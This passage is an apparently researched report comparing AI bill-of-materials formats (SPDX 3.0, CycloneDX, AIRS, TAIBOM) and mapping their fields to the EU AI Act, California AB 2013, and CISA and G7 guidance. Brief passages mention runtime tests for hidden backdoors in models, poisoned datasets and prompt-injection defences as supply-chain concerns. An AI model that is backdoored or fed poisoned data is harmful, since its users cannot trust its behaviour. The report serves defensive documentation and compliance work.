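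They compared 26 AIRS fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and judged SPDX much closer to their needs. Their table shows a smaller gap, with nine matches for SPDX and seven for CycloneDX. The table also seems to underrate both formats, because it omits SPDX's support for file checksums and CycloneDX's support for evaluation results in its model cards.

The comparison is more convincing on three kinds of information for which neither standard has dedicated fields:

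- Safe file loading: some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can run malicious code when someone opens them. AIRS records which formats are allowed and which files it blocked.
- Adapters: these are small sets of extra weights that change how a finished model behaves. AIRS lists them and where they attach.
- Runtime tests: AIRS runs the model to look for hidden backdoors or signs that it saw particular data in training.

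In a demonstration on a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, AIRS blocked an unsafe file and another in which the team had changed a single byte. Its test for contaminated data was much weaker, scoring 0.646 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a sample of only 30. Nathanson and colleagues recommend using such tests to decide what to investigate, not to certify a model, so the tests can't yet confirm that a trainedOn link is true.

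*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trusted AI Bill of Materials to detect tampering. It uses signed records for datasets, training code, weights and the finished system, each with a cryptographic hash (a kind of checksum). The records link to one another, so a customer can trace a deployed model back to its data. If someone swaps a dataset after its maker has signed for it, the hash no longer matches.

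A signature shows who made a claim and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the data was sound. Safronov and colleagues say their scheme depends on trustworthy data providers and signers. They haven't yet worked out how to withdraw signatures when someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned. For datasets of many petabytes, they suggest signing samples instead of the whole dataset.

Their paper also states that SPDX treats datasets as generic files or packages and has no specific schema for their structure, role or provenance. This is wrong for version 3.0, which has a dedicated element type for datasets, fields for their provenance and a trainedOn link to show their role. The paper mentions a field called "licenseConcluded", which belongs to SPDX 2, so the comparison may rest on the older version. The criticism of structure is fairer, since the profile has no dedicated field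 for how a dataset is split into training and test portions.

TAIBOM's stronger point is about proof, since SPDX doesn't require signatures. A supplier could address this within SPDX by including the optional checksums in the AI BOM and signing the finished file.

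## How the fields relate to the EU AI Act and other rules

A law might give suppliers a reason to produce AI BOMs even if few customers ask for them. SPDX's developers have compared their fields with several laws and standards, starting with the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Rajbahadur and colleagues took 14 items of information from two of the Act's articles and found a place in SPDX for 13 of them.

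### Registering high-risk systems

Article 49 requires a company to register itself and its system in an EU database before it sells AI for certain sensitive purposes, which the Act classes as high-risk. Annex VIII lists the details it must register. Article 60 covers trials of such systems in real-world conditions, and Annex IX lists what the company must register about each trial. Ranking job applications is one of the high-risk uses. For example, a company might sell a program that does this, and a city council might use it to shortlist candidates.

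Much of the company's registration has an obvious place in SPDX. The company is the supplier, the trade name is the element's name, and the intended purpose can go into informationAboutApplication as prose. Annex VIII also requires the system's status, including whether the company has recalled it. SPDX has a general field for the level of support, with values such as "deployed" and "endOfSupport", but no value for a recall.

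Other items are themselves documents, such as the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity, in which the company states that its system meets the Act. The white paper by Bennet and colleagues gives the mapping line by line. Five of the 13 matches rely on a link to a separate document. Validation checks only the form of the link, not the document's contents.

The white paper also maps the deployer's contact details to suppliedBy, which is a doubtful match. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses a system, in this case the council, which has to register because it is a public authority. The supplier in SPDX is whoever distributed the package, in this case the software company. The field takes only one value, so an author who entered the council could not also enter the company. A search for all of the company's products would then miss this one, and anyone who found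 a fault might report it to the council instead of the company.

SPDX has no place for one item, the "parties involved in testing". If the company tested its program with the council and a hospital, an AI BOM could hold contact details for all three, but SPDX has no relationship to show that they took part in the test. Its testedOn relationship connects a model to test data.

Suriyawongkul and Bennet did the mapping, and Rajbahadur and Stewart reviewed it. All four had helped write the standard. A stricter reviewer from outside the group might have counted the deployer as a second gap.

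Even if the SPDX fields matched the Act's requirements perfectly, filling them in would not make a company compliant. The company has to enter its details in the EU database, not just keep an SPDX file on its own server. Before a trial, it also needs an authority to approve its testing plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. An AI BOM can, however, save the company from collecting the same facts twice.

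### Technical documentation for high-risk systems

Besides registration, the Act requires technical documentation. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write this documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date, so that authorities can assess whether the system meets the Act. Annex IV lists the required contents, which go well beyond the 14 items in the mapping. The table compares some of Annex IV's main requirements with SPDX 3.0.

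| Annex IV requirement | Nearest place in SPDX | What the fields leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and version | suppliedBy, packageVersion | Little |
| Pre-trained models and tools from third parties | Separate elements and links between them | How the provider used or changed them, except as prose |
| Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | trainedOn, dataCollectionProcess, dataPreprocessing | A dedicated field for labelling |
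| Computing resources for development and testing | informationAboutTraining | A dedicated field |
| Human oversight | autonomyType | An assessment of the measures needed |
| Test results, with dated and signed reports | metric, plus a link | The reports themselves |
| Risk management | safetyRiskAssessment, plus a link | The risks, and what the provider did about them |
| Standards applied | standardCompliance | How the provider met the requirements where it didn't apply a standard |
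| Monitoring after sale | A link | The plan itself |

SPDX suits the parts of Annex IV that amount to an inventory. It is less useful where the provider has to explain a decision, such as why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. The company with the job-application program might report an accuracy of 92%, but an authority would also want to know whether the program was less accurate for older applicants and why the company thought the remaining errors acceptable. An author could put all of this into free text or a linked report, but SPDX would then serve mainly as a way to find the documentation.

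These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act a few days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, most of the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The postponement affects only Chapter III of the Act, which includes Articles 11 and 49, so it doesn't cover Article 60, on trials, which is in Chapter VI.

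The amendment also gives somewhat larger companies some of the relief available to small ones, including a simpler form of technical documentation. According to White & Case, this makes it easier to show compliance without removing many of the underlying requirements.

### General-purpose models and the public summary

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build into their products. Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply. The Omnibus did not delay these rules, according to Sarah Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

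Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities. Annex XI lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computation used in training and energy consumption. SPDX has a structured field for energy consumption, but it records the number of parameters and the computation as free text. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

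Article 53(1)(d) also requires a public summary of the content used for training, and open-source providers are not exempt. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. It starts with the provider, the model, and the kinds and approximate amounts of data. It then covers sources in several groups:

- Public datasets: the provider must name the large ones.
- Private datasets: the provider must state whether it licensed content commercially, and describe other private collections.
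- Scraped websites: the provider must describe its crawlers and list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.
- User data and synthetic data: the provider must state whether it used either and give some details.

A last part covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The Dataset profile fits the first group best. Each named dataset can have its own entry and a trainedOn link from the model. For scraped material, the profile has only dataCollectionProcess, so a list of thousands of domains would have to go into a paragraph of text or a linked file. The profile has no dedicated field for opt-outs. Its datasetSize field is in bytes, whereas the template uses measures such as tokens of text or hours of video.

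A program would also have trouble producing the summary from an AI BOM. It would need to sort the datasets into the template's groups, but the profile has no field for whether a provider scraped a dataset, licensed it, collected it from users or generated it. The datasetAvailability field records only how other people can obtain the data. A provider could add the missing categories through SPDX's Extension profile.

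In other respects, an AI BOM can contain more detail than the summary. It can list each dataset's licence, known biases and checksum, none of which the template requires. A provider might be willing to share those details with a customer in confidence but unwilling to publish them.

### Does the Act require an AI BOM?

The EU AI Act doesn't require any bill of materials or mention SPDX. Where it refers to existing forms of documentation, it uses terms from AI research. Annex IV calls for datasheets on training data, and a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) encourages developers of open-source AI components to use model cards and data sheets.

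Some companies that write about AI BOMs or sell tools for them suggest otherwise. SoftwareSeni's *EU AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act Supply Chain Obligations Explained* presents an AI BOM as the way to implement Article 53(1)(d), by extending the summary into a machine-readable record of data and licences. tinytools' *What is an AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM)?*, which promotes an AI BOM generator, calls AI BOMs "effectively mandatory" and cites Article 53 and Annex IV.

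Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a summary of training content, which a recital describes as "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". An AI BOM is a different document that lists components with their versions and dependencies. A provider can meet the duty without one by accurately completing the Commission's template and publishing it. A provider that publishes no summary would be in breach, even if it had an excellent AI BOM.

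The claim about Annex IV has a better basis, since the technical documentation has to cover third-party models and training data, and an AI BOM is a sensible way to organise this information. But tinytools also writes that most providers use an AI BOM for this purpose, which is hard to believe because the duty is still a year away for stand-alone systems and published SPDX AI BOMs are rare.

Article 25(4) is the closest the Act comes to a duty about components. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components, specifying the information and technical help the provider needs from them. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act leaves the format to the parties, so a provider could use the agreement to require an SPDX file with a trainedOn link and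 test results.

Standards could eventually make SPDX more important. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. White & Case noted after the Omnibus took effect that many of the relevant standards and guidelines were still in development, so it is too early to say whether the final versions will encourage providers to use SPDX.

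*TR-03183-2* (2025), a guideline on ordinary SBOMs from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, raised the minimum version of SPDX from 2.2.1 to 3.0.1. Version 3.0.1 includes the AI and Dataset profiles, but both are optional. The guideline is a national technical document, not a harmonised standard.

### Component lists in other laws and guidance

Several laws and policies besides the AI Act deal with component lists or training data. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from several other countries, gives voluntary guidance for software in general, and a list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) gives voluntary guidance for AI.

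| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Status | AI-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Law; SBOM duty applies from 11 December 2027 | None in the SBOM |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Companies seeking clearance for "cyber devices", such as medical devices that connect to the internet | Law, in effect since March 2023 | None in the SBOM |
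| US federal purchasing policy | Federal agencies, which decide what to require from suppliers | Risk-based approach since January 2026 | None |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Law; took effect on 1 January 2026 | Training data |
| CISA's minimum elements | Nobody | Published in July 2026 | None |
| G7 minimum elements | Nobody | Published in May 2026 | Models, datasets and AI security |

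The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies. They must include it in the technical documentation, which authorities can inspect, but they don't have to publish it. For software with a built-in language model, the SBOM doesn't have to cover the model's training data.

US medical-device law also requires an SBOM of commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has indicated that it may refuse to accept an application with a deficient SBOM, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Rajbahadur and colleagues also compared SPDX with FDA guidance and Article 10 of the EU's medical-device regulation, and found a place in SPDX for every element they considered.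 They say this is partly because the rules often call for a "summary" or "description", which can go into a free-text field such as informationAboutApplication.

US federal purchasing rules have become looser. A 2021 executive order led to the first official US baseline for SBOMs, and later memoranda directed agencies to obtain security attestations from suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew those memoranda and left agencies to judge the risks themselves. Morgan Lewis describes a similar retreat in a 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. The Commerce Department had proposed that companies file a bill of materials with their annual declarations, but the final rule lets them keep supporting documents and provide them on request. Friedman and Leiserson recommend a similar interim step for AI.

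California's AB 2013 comes closest to the Dataset profile. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data online, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted work. They must also give the approximate number of data points, which has no dedicated field in SPDX. The law doesn't prescribe a machine-readable format, so a web page is enough.

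CISA's list adds nothing specific to AI, but a model entry can conform to SPDX's AI profile and still fall short of CISA's baseline for ordinary software. CISA has replaced the supplier in the 2021 baseline with the producer, the organisation that created the component, because "supplier" was ambiguous when a distributor was involved. It also expects a checksum, or a statement that its value is unknown, and wants authors to distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. The AI profile leaves the originator and the checksum optional, and noAssertion doesn't make that distinction. CISA names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats and recommends that organisations accept either.

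The G7 list is more ambitious. Its text has 50 elements (Friedman and Leiserson reported 48) in seven groups: the document itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. SPDX appears only in an example of where to record a model's licence. The list includes model checksums, statistical properties of datasets and defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input), and its examples include the number of parameters and the context length. SPDX can hold checksums but has no dedicated fields for the rest.

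The G7 list has no separate elements for bias or energy use, both of which SPDX covers. The G7 group also considered a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help people assess the damage from a compromised agent, but decided against it because countries may handle the matter differently, including through safety rules. SPDX has a field for autonomy, autonomyType.

Morgan Lewis sees some overlap between the G7 list and the documentation in Annex IV of the AI Act, and expects the list to influence contracts and purchasing even though it is voluntary. A company preparing for both could start with the items they share, such as the origin of models and data.

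### Ethics standards

Rajbahadur and colleagues also compared SPDX with the IEEE 7000 series, a family of voluntary standards on the ethical design of autonomous and intelligent systems. They report that SPDX aligns with more than 40 subclauses from eight of the standards, on subjects such as transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, and put the overall coverage at over 90%. As with the AI Act, they chose the clauses they considered most relevant to software supply chains, so the percentage doesn't apply to the standards as a whole.

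The identified gaps include data about children and students, environmental and social governance, and "robotic nudging", the use of robots to influence what people do. A school choosing a tutoring robot, for example, couldn't search suppliers' AI BOMs for a standard entry on how each supplier handles pupils' data.
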